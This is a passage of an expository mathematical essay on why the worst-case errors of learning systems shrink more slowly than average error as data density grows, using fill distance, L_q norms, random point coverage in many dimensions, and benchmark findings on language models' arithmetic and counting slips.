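# How worst-case competence gaps shrink with data density compared with average error

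## Competence gaps, sample points and the ways to measure error

A learning system that trains on more examples makes smaller errors on average, but its largest errors may shrink more slowly, or hardly at all. We can use approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a function can be recovered from its values at a limited number of points, to work out both rates and why they differ.

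Language models give examples of the difference. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to multiply pairs of whole numbers without tools or written working. The model got all 15,876 products right when neither factor exceeded 126, but for 127 × 82 it answered 10314 instead of 10414.

Newer models still make such slips, but less often. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 elementary questions to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, six times each. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered correctly on 96 to 98% of single tries. Yet in one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures. The test includes only questions that at least one of an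 earlier set of models had answered incorrectly, so its percentages reflect a deliberate search for weak spots, not everyday use. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) calls this mix of strong performance and failures on particular inputs "jagged competence".

Average accuracy is a poor guide to where a model first fails. Sato also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters both scored 98.6%, with 140 and 141 errors. But the 32-billion version first failed when the larger factor reached 34, and the 72-billion version when it reached 43. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy from 75.9% to 79.3%, but the first failure came earlier, at 16 instead of 21.

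### Tasks laid out in space

In the theory, a task space is the set of possible inputs or tasks, with a distance that measures how different two of them are. For multiplication, it could be a grid on which 127 × 82 is one step from 126 × 82. Sample points are the tasks for which the learner has seen the right answer, and N is their number. Data density is the number of sample points per unit of task space, which may vary between regions. A hole is a region with no sample points, and a competence gap is a region where the learner's error is large.

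A hole in the data does not necessarily create a competence gap. If the right answers change in a simple way across the hole, the learner can infer them from the sample points around it.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic model on this picture. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at scattered "knowledge points". It interpolates between them, so its error is small near a point and large midway between widely spaced points. Gans calls a region of high error a "hole", which corresponds to a competence gap as defined above. Gans describes the representation as "obviously stylised", and it idealises two things in particular.

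It assumes the answers at sample points are exact. A real network can get one of its own training examples wrong, and it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the unreliability they measured to questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others.

The picture also assumes that we know the distance between tasks, which is a much bigger assumption for language than for a multiplication table. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items in a row. One frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did. To a person, these are the same task. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one variant of a task only weakly predicted failure on other variants of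 the same task. Either competence gaps are very narrow, or variants that seem close to people are not close in the sense that determines the model's errors.

A failure also doesn't prove that there was a gap in the training data. Sato compared the Qwen2.5 models' multiplication answers with how often each product appears in C4, a large public collection of web text. The correlation between frequency and correctness was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. C4 is only a stand-in for the models' training data, but the drop suggests that missing examples explain little of what the largest model gets wrong. Sato reads the drop as a shift from memorised products to something like long multiplication. Theorems about sampling hold for an idealised case, so measurements are needed to tell how far they apply to a trained network.

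### Five points on a line

Let the task space be the interval from 0 to 1, and let the right answer at task x be x². The learner has seen the answers at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and it joins neighbouring answers with straight lines. The sample points leave three holes of length 0.2 and one of length 0.4.

Inside a hole of length h that runs from a to b, the error of the straight line is exactly (x − a)(b − x). The error peaks at h²/4 in the middle, and the area under the error curve is h³/6. The distance to the nearest sample point also peaks in the middle, at h/2, and the area under its curve is h²/4. The largest peaks among the four holes give the worst cases, and the areas summed over the holes give the totals needed for the averages.

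| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Fill distance | Largest distance from any task to its nearest sample point | 0.2, at x = 0.8 |
| Mean distance | Distance from a task to its nearest sample point, averaged over task space | 0.07 |
| Average error | Error averaged over tasks, under a stated distribution of tasks (here uniform) | 0.0147 |
| Worst error | Largest error at any task in the space | 0.04, at x = 0.8 |
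| Tail share | Share of tasks on which the error exceeds a stated tolerance (here 0.03) | 20%, from x = 0.7 to 0.9 |

Fill distance is also called the covering radius or mesh norm. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The Covering Radius of Randomly Distributed Points on a Manifold*, define it as the radius of the largest ball centred in the space with no sample point inside.

Adding a sixth sample point at 0.8 cuts the learner's worst error from 0.04 to 0.01 and its average error from 0.0147 to 0.0067. Adding it at 0.1 instead leaves the worst error at 0.04 and lowers the average only slightly, to 0.0137. The extra point lowers the average error in both cases, but it lowers the worst error only when it falls in the largest gap between sample points.

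The error depends on the target as well as the sample points. If the right answer had been x instead of x², the same gaps between points would have produced no error anywhere.

When a grader marks a language model's answers only right or wrong, the error at each task is 0 or 1. A single failure then puts the worst error at 1, and the tail share equals the average error for any tolerance between 0 and 1. Repeated tries restore the distinction between the measures. With six tries per question, as in *Humanity's First Exam*, the error at a question becomes its failure rate, and the tail share is the fraction of questions whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance.

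### From average to worst: the L_q norms

Average error and worst error are the two ends of a scale. For a number q of at least 1, raise the error at each task to the power q, average over the task space, and take the q-th root:

‖e‖_q = ( ∫ |e(x)|^q dx )^(1/q), for a task space of total volume 1.

At q = 1 this is the average error. At q = 2 it is the root-mean-square error. As q grows, large errors dominate the average more and more, and in the limit, q = infinity, only the largest one counts. That limit is the worst error, also called the uniform or sup-norm error. For the five points above:

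| q | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_q norm of the error | 0.0147 | 0.0193 | 0.0254 | 0.0320 | 0.0400 |

The L_p norm of the error never falls as p increases, and how steeply it rises depends on how concentrated the error is. If a learner is perfect except on one millionth of the task space, where its error is 1, its L_1 norm is 0.000001, its L_2 norm 0.001, its L_6 norm 0.1 and its L_infinity norm 1. Judged only by its average error, this learner would seem nearly flawless, but its worst error is the same as that of a learner that has an error of 1 everywhere.

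The same scale applies to distances. Krieg and Sonnleitner (2020), in *Random points are optimal for the approximation of Sobolev functions*, study the whole family of norms of the function that gives each task's distance to its nearest sample point. On a space of volume 1, the norm at exponent 1 is the mean distance and the norm at infinity is the fill distance.

### Reading a rate

Results in this field usually take the form of a rate, such as N^(-1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the task space. A rate describes how a quantity shrinks as N grows, leaving out constant factors. The simplest way to interpret one is to work out how much data it takes to halve the quantity. For N^(-1/d), halving takes 2^d times as much data: twice as much on a line, four times on a plane, 1,024 times in ten dimensions and about a million times in twenty. More generally, halving N^(-a) takes 2^(1/a)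 times the data. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the rate appears as a straight line of slope −a, which is how one estimates it from measurements. *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional $C^r$-functions* (2018) also studies the inverse problem of finding the smallest number of function values that guarantees an error below a given ε. If the error is N^(-1/d), that number is ε^(-d), so an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions requires ten billion samples.

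The rate N^(-1/d) comes from a volume argument. If r is the fill distance, no task is farther than r from its nearest sample point, so balls of radius r around the N sample points must cover the whole space. The volume of a ball grows as r^d, so N times r^d must stay above some constant, and r cannot fall faster than N^(-1/d). Reznikov and Saff prove this bound for every placement of the points, in spaces much more general than a cube.

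The mean distance obeys the same limit. Krieg and Sonnleitner shrink the balls until they fill at most half of the space. Every task in the other half then lies farther from any sample than a constant times N^(-1/d), so the average over all tasks cannot fall faster than that. Well-placed points reach the limit for both distances, so dimension alone does not make the worst distance shrink more slowly than the average one. The rates can differ when the placement is less than ideal, though sometimes only slightly. Reznikov and Saff show that for points drawn uniformly at random, the fill distance exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows only like (log N)^(1/d).

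A rate leaves out constant factors, so two quantities with the same rate can still differ greatly in size. For example, the worst error shrinks at the same rate as the average error whether it is 1.5 times the average at every N or a thousand times.

### Two meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" can refer to inputs or to targets. So far it has meant, for a fixed target, the task on which the learner errs most. Numerical analysts more often fix the sample points and the method, and use "worst case" to mean the function, within some class, on which the method does worst.

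Krieg and Sonnleitner take the best method for the given sample points, then the hardest target in the class, and measure the error on that target in an L_q norm. Using the hardest target makes this a worst-case analysis in the numerical analyst's sense. The value of q separately determines how much the worst inputs count, so at q = 1 the result is an average error over inputs for the hardest target.

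The five points show how much the error depends on the target. Among functions whose second derivative never exceeds 2 in absolute value, x² is the hardest target for a learner that draws straight lines between samples, because its error is the largest possible at every task.

| Target | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 |
| x³/3 | 0.0097 | 0.0321 |
| x², the hardest in the class | 0.0147 | 0.0400 |

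Unless the class of functions is restricted, the error in the bottom row would have no upper limit, because a function can take any value inside a hole.

Error can also be averaged over targets. *On the Power of Function Values for the Approximation Problem in Various Settings* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2010) covers worst-case, average-case and randomised settings, with the norm for the error chosen separately. In Gans's version, the true answers follow a random path, and the error at a task is the expected squared error over all paths that fit the known points.

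A model is trained to learn one target function, not a whole class. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) acknowledges that this is the usual situation in applications, and treats the class as a description of what is known about the target in advance. The worst-case error over the class is then the best guarantee that this knowledge can support. If that error shrinks slowly, some function in the class is that hard to learn, but not necessarily arithmetic or English.

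### What it means for the worst error to lag behind

To say that competence gaps shrink more slowly than average error could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The rate at which the worst error falls as N grows determines how large N must be to guarantee that the error stays below a given level on every task.

The ratio of worst to average error can grow even while both errors fall, but it does not always grow. For x² with evenly spaced points a distance h apart, the worst error is h²/4 and the average is h²/6, so the ratio stays at 1.5 as data is added. Reznikov and Saff give an example in which the space consists of the interval from 0 to 1 and an isolated point at 2, and all samples come from the interval. The fill distance never drops below 1, but the mean distance to the nearest sample goes to zero because the isolated point has no length and does not affect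 the mean. If the samples do not determine the right answer at 2, the worst error does not shrink and the ratio grows without limit.

The tail share is often the most useful figure for someone who gives a model many tasks and can tolerate small errors. It can never exceed the average error divided by the tolerance. For the five points, that ceiling is 49%, while the true share is 20%. The tail share can also reach exactly zero with finite data. For x², four evenly spaced points are enough to bring every error below 0.03. In the example with the isolated point, a tail share measured by length can also fall to zero, even though the learner still fails at 2.

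## Points on a line: average, experienced and worst error worked out

In the five-point example, the sample points had fixed positions. Gans's model places them at random, and that alone makes the worst error fall more slowly than the average error. The model is simple enough that each kind of error has a formula.

### How the model works

The sample points form a Poisson process of density λ along the line of tasks. This means they land independently of each other, with an average of λ per unit of length. The distance from one point to the next follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, so most holes are short and a few are much longer than average.

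The right answers follow a random path called Brownian motion. Between two tasks a distance s apart, the answer changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance s. Neighbouring tasks therefore have similar answers, but the path is too rough to have a slope at any point. Gans chose Brownian motion because it makes interpolation easy to calculate, not because real tasks behave this way.

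Between sample points, the learner makes the best possible guess. Take a hole of length X (a "gap" in Gans's terms) and a task at distance s from its left end. The left sample point alone predicts the answer with variance s, and the right one alone with variance X − s. These two errors are independent, so the best guess weights each prediction by the inverse of its variance. The guesses form a straight line between the two known answers, with error variance

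σ² = s(X − s)/X.

This variance is the expected squared error at the task. It peaks at X/4 in the middle of the hole and averages X/6 across it. Doubling the length of a hole doubles the expected squared error, so the typical error grows by a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of four for the target x² in the previous section.

### Why a random task lies in a longer hole than average

The average hole has length 1/λ, but a random task is more likely to fall in a long hole than a short one, because long holes take up more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres over the walk. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

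In a Poisson process, the distance from any task to the next sample point on its right averages 1/λ, and so does the distance to the next one on its left. The hole around a random task therefore has mean length 2/λ, twice the average over holes. Since the error within a hole averages one sixth of its length, the average error over tasks is

(1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ).

Evenly spaced points would give an average error of 1/(6λ), so random placement doubles it. For other spacing patterns, Gans derives (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the hole lengths divided by their mean. CV is 0 for even spacing and 1 for a Poisson process.

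Some benchmarks understate the error users experience by the same factor of two. A test that weights every hole equally, whatever its length, measures an average error of 1/(6λ), while users experience an average of 1/(3λ). Gans argues that many benchmarks resemble this test because they weight each subject or task family equally. However, a benchmark that drew its tasks the way users do would measure the correct average.

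The revised version of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) focuses on this mismatch, comparing the mix of tasks in a benchmark with the mix an organisation actually has. Its abstract no longer mentions Brownian motion, Poisson points or scaling. Deployment is worse than the benchmark suggests only if the organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. This claim is more general than the factor of two, and probably safer, since it doesn't require real tasks to lie on a line.

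### The worst error

Gans doesn't calculate the worst error over the whole task space. The derivation here is not in the paper, but it uses the same assumptions and a known result about random points on an interval.

Let the task space have length 1 and contain N random sample points, so that λ = N. Suppose that the learner also knows the answers at both ends, which leaves N + 1 holes. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, shows that the longest hole has an expected length of

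(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)) / (N + 1),

which is close to (ln N)/N when N is large. A rough argument gives the same answer. A given hole is longer than X with probability of about e^(−NX), so about N e^(−NX) holes are longer than X. That number falls to one when X = (ln N)/N.

The error peaks at a quarter of the hole's length, so the worst error is about (ln N)/(4N). Dividing by the average error, 1/(3N), gives

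worst error / average error ≈ 0.75 ln N.

The ratio is about 5 at a thousand points and 10 at a million (5.6 and 10.8 by the exact sum). With evenly spaced points it would be 1.5 at any N. Random placement therefore only doubles the average error, but the factor by which it increases the worst error keeps growing with N.

But the growth is slow. Starting from 1,000 points, halving the average error takes 1,000 more points, and halving the worst error takes about 1,200 more. So on a line, random gaps in the data make the worst error shrink only slightly more slowly than the average error.

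The longest hole varies from one random draw to the next. Schlemm (2014), in *Limiting distribution of the maximal distance between random points on a circle*, proves that N times the hole's length, minus ln N, converges to the Gumbel distribution. Its spread implies that the ratio of worst to average error has a standard deviation of about 1, whether there are a thousand points or a million.

Filling the longest hole reduces the worst error only a little, because the next one is nearly as long. By Pinelis's formula, the second-longest hole is on average shorter than the longest by only 1/(N + 1), the length of an average hole. At a thousand points, an extra point in the middle of the longest hole would lower the worst error by about 13%. Gans shows that this is also the best place for one extra point to reduce average error, and at a thousand points it reduces that error about as much as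 14 random points would.

The ratio of 0.75 ln N compares expected squared errors. Its square root compares errors in the units of the answer, and is about 2.4 at a thousand points and 3.3 at a million. But this still averages over all the paths the right answers could have taken. On any single path, the largest squared error is bigger, because somewhere along the line the path is unusually far from the learner's guess. Relative to the average, it grows roughly as (ln N)².

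### Does unevenness grow with more data?

Gans concludes that adding data doesn't change how uneven performance is. More points shrink the holes in proportion, so the CV stays at 1. If we divide the error at each task by the average error, the distribution of the results is the same at every density.

This is consistent with a ratio that grows with N, because the worst error is a maximum over all the holes, and there are more holes as N rises. The largest draw from a fixed distribution tends to increase with the number of draws.

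The same effect appears if the task space grows while the density stays the same. *Maximal gaps between prime k-tuples* (2013) finds that when random events occur at a mean interval a over a total time T, the longest interval averages about a ln(T/a) + 0.58a. Here T/a corresponds to the number of holes. A model that covers twice as many tasks at the same density has the same average error as before, but a slightly larger worst error.

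For a user with a fixed number of tasks, the largest error does not grow relative to the average. At any density, about one task in 90 has an error more than four times the average, so someone with 90 random tasks should expect about one such error. The largest error among those 90 tasks shrinks in proportion to the average as density increases. The growing ratio of worst to average error matters to someone who needs a guarantee for every task, or to a provider whose many users together try almost every task.

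### How fast failures above a fixed tolerance disappear

Suppose a user can tolerate an expected squared error of up to q. Since the error in a hole of length X peaks at X/4, a hole contains an unacceptable task only if it is longer than 4q. The probability that a given hole is that long is e^(−4λq), which falls exponentially as the density λ rises.

Gans gives the share of tasks within tolerance as an integral, and the tail share is one minus that. It simplifies to

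tail share = 2λq e^(−2λq) K₁(2λq),

where K₁ is a standard function called a modified Bessel function. For large λq, the tail share is close to √(πλq) e^(−4λq). The table sets the tolerance at 1/3,000, which is the average error with a thousand sample points.

| Sample points | Average error / tolerance | Expected worst error / tolerance | Tail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.6 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 12% |
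| 4,000 | 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.007% |

In this model, eight times as much data cuts the average error to an eighth, the worst error to about a sixth, and the tail share, which measures failures above a fixed tolerance, by a factor of more than 5,000. Whether "rare failures shrink slowly" is true therefore depends on whether it refers to the worst error, which shrinks more slowly than the average, or to the tail share, which shrinks much faster.

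How much data a guarantee requires also depends on the tolerance. With 1,000 points, the average error falls to the tolerance, but the expected worst error doesn't fall that far until there are about 7,100. Even with 8,000 points, about one random sample in six leaves a gap long enough to contain a failure.

### When to rely on the model

Gans uses these errors to ask when someone should use an AI system. A perfect answer is worth 1, and the value falls in proportion to the error, reaching zero at σ² = q. Not using the system is also worth zero. A low q represents high stakes, where even small errors cancel the benefit.

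A "blind" user can't tell which answers are reliable and must accept all of them or none. Such a user should adopt the system if the average error is no greater than q, which means

q ≥ 1/(3λ).

At this threshold, the blind user gains nothing on average, because the harm the system does on 39% of tasks cancels out the benefit from the other 61%.

A user who knows the error at each task can accept only the good answers. By Gans's formulas, this user gains an average of 0.34 per task at the same threshold. With half as many sample points, a blind user should refuse the system, while an informed user would still gain 0.18 by using it for 35% of tasks. With twice the threshold number of points, the blind user gains 0.50 and the informed user 0.55. Knowing where the system fails is therefore worth most when the system is mediocre. Real users have to learn from experience where it fails, which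 can be slow when tasks vary in many ways.

The blind user's rule depends only on average error because losses are proportional to squared error. Gans also considers users for whom large errors are disproportionately costly. If one system has the lower average error and another makes fewer very large errors, users with low stakes should choose the first, and users with high enough stakes should choose the second. A ranking by average error therefore can't suit both groups.

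Extra computation at the time of answering can also limit the largest errors. Gans models a "reasoning" mode as one additional, noisy piece of evidence about the task. If that evidence has variance v, the error falls from σ² to σ²v/(σ² + v), which is below v however long the hole. If v equals the average error at a thousand points, reasoning would cut the error in the middle of the longest hole from 5.6 times that average to 0.85 times. At a sample point it would change nothing, since the answer there is already exact. Whether reasoning in real models supplies independent evidence of this kind is an empirical question.

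### What the formulas depend on

The factor 0.75 ln N applies to the rough target. For the smooth target x² from the previous section, randomly placed points give an average error of about 1/N² and a worst error, in the longest hole, of about (ln N)²/(4N²). Both errors are far smaller than for a Brownian path, but the ratio of worst to average error is larger, about 12 for a thousand points.

The logarithm comes from the exponential distribution of hole lengths, in which very long holes are extremely rare. Gans also considers a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a hole longer than X falls only as X^(−α). The average error over tasks is then infinite unless α is greater than 2, and even in that case the longest of N holes exceeds the average hole by a factor that grows as N^(1/α). The worst error would then lag behind the average error by a power of N, which grows much faster than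 a logarithm.

The model also assumes that λ is the same everywhere. Gans notes that if the density varied, some regions would remain hard even when the total amount of data was large. In more than one dimension, a random task is still more likely to lie in a large empty region than in a small one. But the error depends on the region's shape as well as its size, so the factor of two for the average error may not hold.

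## How fast the largest hole shrinks in many dimensions

When N data points are placed at random on a line, the longest hole is about ln N times as long as the average one. Most tasks vary in more than one way, so a realistic task space has more dimensions. In many dimensions, distances to the data shrink much more slowly as N grows, and the largest distance is closer to the average in relative terms.

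### A limit for every placement

The volume argument behind the rate N^(−1/d) also gives a constant. Let the task space have volume 1, and let v_d be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (v_2 is π, and v_10 is about 2.55). Balls of radius r around N sample points can cover the space only if N v_d r^d is at least 1, so the fill distance is never below

R = (N v_d)^(−1/d).

The constant is smaller for the mean distance. At most a share (r/R)^d of the tasks can lie within r of a sample point, so the mean distance is at least R × d/(d + 1). Reaching this minimum would require balls of radius R around the sample points to cover every task without overlapping. In ten dimensions, even this ideal arrangement would leave the average task 0.91R from the data.

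Breger, Ehler and Gräf (2016) prove in *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* that on smooth curved spaces, points designed for exact numerical integration achieve the best possible rate for both distances.

A set of points can have a good mean distance but a poor fill distance. Krieg and Sonnleitner consider N points that cover a d-dimensional space evenly except for one large hole. They find that the hole's radius can be of order N^(−1/(d(d+1))) without slowing the rate at which the mean distance shrinks. For a million points on a plane, this radius is about 0.1, while the typical distance to a sample is of order 0.001. In ten dimensions the exponent is only −1/110, so the hole hardly has to shrink as points are added.

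### How far a task lies from random data

Suppose now that the sample points land independently and uniformly, and take a task that is not close to the edge of the space. One sample point misses the ball of radius r around this task with probability 1 − v_d r^d. All N points miss it with probability (1 − v_d r^d)^N, which is close to

exp(−N v_d r^d) = exp(−(r/R)^d).

This is also the expected share of tasks that lie farther than r from any sample. *Random point sets on the sphere* (Brauchart, Reznikov and colleagues, 2018) uses the same limit for the chance that a cap on a sphere contains no points. If a learner's error depends only on the distance to the nearest sample and rises with it, the formula also gives the tail share when the tolerance equals the error at distance r.

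The area under this curve is the mean distance, Γ(1 + 1/d) × R. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and Γ(1 + 1/d) always lies between 0.88 and 1. Krieg and Sonnleitner prove that the mean distance of random points approaches Γ(1 + 1/d) × R as N grows.

With random points, the mean distance therefore still shrinks at the best possible rate, and the constant is also close to the best. On a line, random placement doubles the mean distance compared with even spacing. On a plane it adds at most 33% to the lowest possible value, and in ten dimensions at most 5%, so careful placement can do little for the average task when d is large.

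### Why the largest hole carries a logarithm

The fill distance of random points includes the extra factor of (ln N)^(1/d) mentioned earlier. We can see where it comes from by cutting the space into m equal cubes. If every cube contains a sample point, no task is farther from the data than the diagonal of a cube, which is √d × m^(−1/d). If some cube is empty, the task at its centre is at least half a side, or ½ m^(−1/d), from the nearest sample. The fill distance therefore depends on how small the cubes can be while each still contains a sample point.

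This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons someone must draw to complete a set. A given cube stays empty with probability about e^(−N/m), so about m e^(−N/m) cubes are empty. That number falls to one when N = m ln m. A million random points dropped into a million cubes leave about 37% of them empty, and filling them all takes about 14.4 million points. A million points can fill about 84,000 cubes. For large N, N points can fill about N/ln N cubes, each with a side of about (ln N/N)^(1/d).

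The count needs some care because an empty cube makes the others slightly more likely to contain points. Reznikov and Saff account for this by calculating the exact probability that at least one of a set of equal, separate regions is empty. Their proof applies to many kinds of spaces, including curved ones.

They also find the exact constant in many cases. On a closed surface without edges, such as a sphere, the expected fill distance approaches R × (ln N)^(1/d). Mathematicians had previously proved this only for the circle and conjectured it for spheres of two or more dimensions.

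### A million points in 1 to 100 dimensions

Dividing the fill distance by the mean distance cancels R and leaves

fill distance / mean distance ≈ (ln N)^(1/d) / Γ(1 + 1/d).

The table applies this to a million random points in a cube of side 1. Opposite faces of the cube are joined, so a path that leaves through one face re-enters through the other and the space has no boundary.

| Dimensions | Mean distance | Fill distance / mean distance, leading term | The same with the next term | Data needed to halve the mean distance |
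|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000005 | 13.8 | 14.4 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 1.5 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.03 | outside the formula's range | about 10^30 times |

Halving the fill distance takes 2.1 times as much data on a line and 4.4 times as much on a plane, slightly more than halving the mean distance takes.

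The same ratios hold on any closed surface with the same number of dimensions. If a million random points landed on the Earth, the average place would be about 11 km from the nearest point, and the most remote place about 53 km.

The "next term" comes from a more precise law for the fill distance. *Random Euclidean coverage from within* (Penrose, 2021) shows that, away from the boundary, when r is the fill distance, N v_d r^d is about ln N + (d − 1) ln ln N, plus a random amount whose typical size does not grow with N. *Random coverage of a manifold with boundary* (Penrose and Yang, 2025) extends the law to curved spaces. In ten dimensions with a million points, the first term is 13.8 and the second is 23.6. The leading term alone therefore badly underestimates the volume of the largest hole, but the error in distance is much smaller because converting volume to distance takes a tenth root.

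The correction grows with dimension because the number of holes does. Brauchart and colleagues define a hole as a largest possible empty cap, with sample points only on its rim. A circle has as many holes as points, and an ordinary sphere has about twice as many. Their formula gives about nine million holes per sample point on a ten-dimensional sphere. The largest of so many holes is bigger than we would expect from counting cells.

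These laws describe the limit of very large N, and they can become accurate slowly as N grows. Penrose and Yang cite an error bound for flat spaces that shrinks only as (ln ln N)/ln N, which is still 0.19 at a million points, before any constant factor.

The theory doesn't hold for the row for 100 dimensions. A ball of radius 2.2 in a cube of side 1 wraps around and overlaps itself, so the formula for its volume no longer applies. Balls of radius R would fit inside the cube only with about 10^70 points or more. The mean distance of 2.2 comes instead from a direct estimate of how far apart random points are. No two tasks in this space are more than 5 apart, so the true ratio of fill distance to mean distance can't exceed about 2.3.

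### Two ways to read the lag

The table can support two opposite-sounding conclusions. One concerns the amount of data, and the other concerns distance.

Bringing the farthest task as close to the data as the average task is today requires of order ln N times as much data. At a million points ln N is 13.8, but the constants and the next term raise the factor to about 17 on a line, 26 on a plane, and 70 or more in ten dimensions. According to Sonnleitner (2022), *The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration*, n random points are about as good as n/ln n optimal ones when the largest hole determines the accuracy. A million random points are then roughly as good as 72,000 optimal ones, up to a constant factor.

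The worst case's lag behind the average, measured in distance, shrinks as the number of dimensions rises. On a line, the farthest task is 14 times as far from the data as the average task, but in ten dimensions it is only 1.5 times as far, because almost every task in a high-dimensional space is far from the data. The share of tasks that lie less than half the mean distance from the nearest sample is 39% on a line, 18% on a plane, and only 0.06% in ten dimensions.

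In many dimensions, the nearest sample is not much closer to a task than a random one. In the ten-dimensional cube with joined faces, a random sample is on average 0.90 away from a task, and the nearest of a million is 0.22 away. In 100 dimensions, the distances are 2.9 and 2.2, so the nearest sample is about three quarters as far away as a random one.

A ratio close to 1 therefore doesn't indicate good coverage. If accuracy depended on having a close example in all ten dimensions, a learner with a million examples would do badly on almost every task, and the worst task would be only slightly worse than the rest. Models that do well on average in such spaces must be using some other structure in the tasks, perhaps smoothness or dependence on only a few of the dimensions.

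### Edges, faces and corners

Real task spaces often have boundaries, because features have a smallest and a largest value. A task at the boundary has samples on fewer sides, which makes large holes more likely there. Reznikov and Saff work out the effect for a ball and a cube. The last three columns of the table show each fill distance divided by that of a space with the same volume and no boundary.

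| Space | Limit of fill distance × (N/ln N)^(1/d) | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-dimensional sphere of radius 1 | ((d + 1) v_(d+1) / v_d)^(1/d) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ball of radius 1 | (2(d − 1)/d)^(1/d) | 1 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Cube of side 1 | (2^(d−1) / (d v_d))^(1/d) | 1 | 1.10 | 1.48 |

The ball's constant is the product of two factors. The first is 2, because a small ball centred on the boundary has only half its volume inside the space and so needs twice the volume to be as likely to contain a sample. The second is (d − 1)/d, because there are only about N^((d−1)/d) places for a hole along the boundary, compared with N in the interior, which multiplies the logarithm by (d − 1)/d. The product, 2(d − 1)/d, equals 1 in two dimensions and exceeds 1 in three or more. Penrose and Yang show that in three or more dimensions the farthest task is very likely to lie near the boundary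 when N is large.

In a cube, several features can be at their limits at once. If j of the d features are, only 1/2^j of a small ball lies inside the cube, and the number of places for a hole is about N^((d−j)/d). The combined factor is

2^j × (1 − j/d).

For a three-dimensional cube, this is 1 in the interior, 4/3 on the faces and edges, and 0 at the corners. In d dimensions, the largest value is 2^(d−1)/d, which occurs on both the one-dimensional edges and the two-dimensional faces. The corners don't affect the limit because their number is fixed, while the number of places along the edges grows with N.

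The shape of the space also matters. Penrose shows that in a three-dimensional solid with flat faces, the farthest point from the data tends to lie on the sharpest edge if the angle there is less than 90 degrees. If every edge has an angle greater than 90 degrees, the farthest point tends to lie on a face. In a cube, where every edge is exactly 90 degrees, either can happen.

With realistic amounts of data, however, the largest hole can still be at a corner. In ten dimensions, only 1/1,024 of a small ball around a corner lies inside the cube. With a million random points, the average corner is about 0.44 from the nearest sample, and the most isolated of the 1,024 corners is about 0.56 away. The limiting formula for the edges gives a fill distance of only 0.44, so a million points are too few for it to apply. If opposite faces were joined, the fill distance would be about 0.33.

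Zhigljavsky and Noonan (2020), in *Covering of high-dimensional cubes and quantization*, reach a similar conclusion for much smaller samples. They study cubes of ten or more dimensions with 100 or 1,000 points, and try to cover 90% or 95% of the volume with equal balls. Efficient arrangements leave the corners uncovered because there are too many of them and they are too hard to reach. For a learner, the corners are the tasks in which every feature takes an extreme value at once. They also find that low-discrepancy sequences, a standard way to spread points evenly, cover such cubes very inefficiently.

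### When no task is farther than r

In a space without a boundary, the share of tasks farther than a fixed distance r from the data is about exp(−N v_d r^d). Doubling the number of data points, N, squares this share, so a share of 10% falls to 1%, and doubling N again reduces it to 0.01%.

In many dimensions, this rapid fall comes only after a long period of almost no progress. Suppose that in ten dimensions a task needs a sample within half the current mean distance to the nearest sample. At present, 99.94% of tasks have no sample that close. Doubling the data reduces this share only to 99.88%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 3,900 times the current amount of data. One more doubling reduces it to 1%.

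The formula never reaches zero, because it gives an average over all random draws. In any single draw, the share is zero once r is larger than the fill distance. For a million points on a plane, the expected share at that distance is about 4 in 100 million. In ten dimensions, it is below one in 10^15.

The last uncovered tasks are therefore almost impossible to find by random testing. According to *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (2022), it is practically impossible to check numerically that balls cover all of a high-dimensional space, but straightforward to check that they cover all but a chosen share. A tester can do the second check by drawing random tasks and counting how many lie too far from the data.

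Covering nearly all tasks also takes much less data than covering every task. In two dimensions, a million random points typically put every task within about 0.0023 of a sample. About 175,000 points put 95% of tasks that close, so covering the last 5% takes more than four fifths of the data. In ten dimensions, fewer than 90,000 points would cover 95% of tasks within the distance at which a million points cover them all.

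## Holes defined by a few features, and which dimension counts

Fill distance treats a hole as a ball, which limits every feature of a task at once. Many gaps in a language model's training data are probably defined by only a few features. For example, "a legal question, in Welsh, about fishing" fixes three features and leaves length, tone, difficulty and everything else free. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, this hole is a box that is narrow along three axes and spans the full range of the others.

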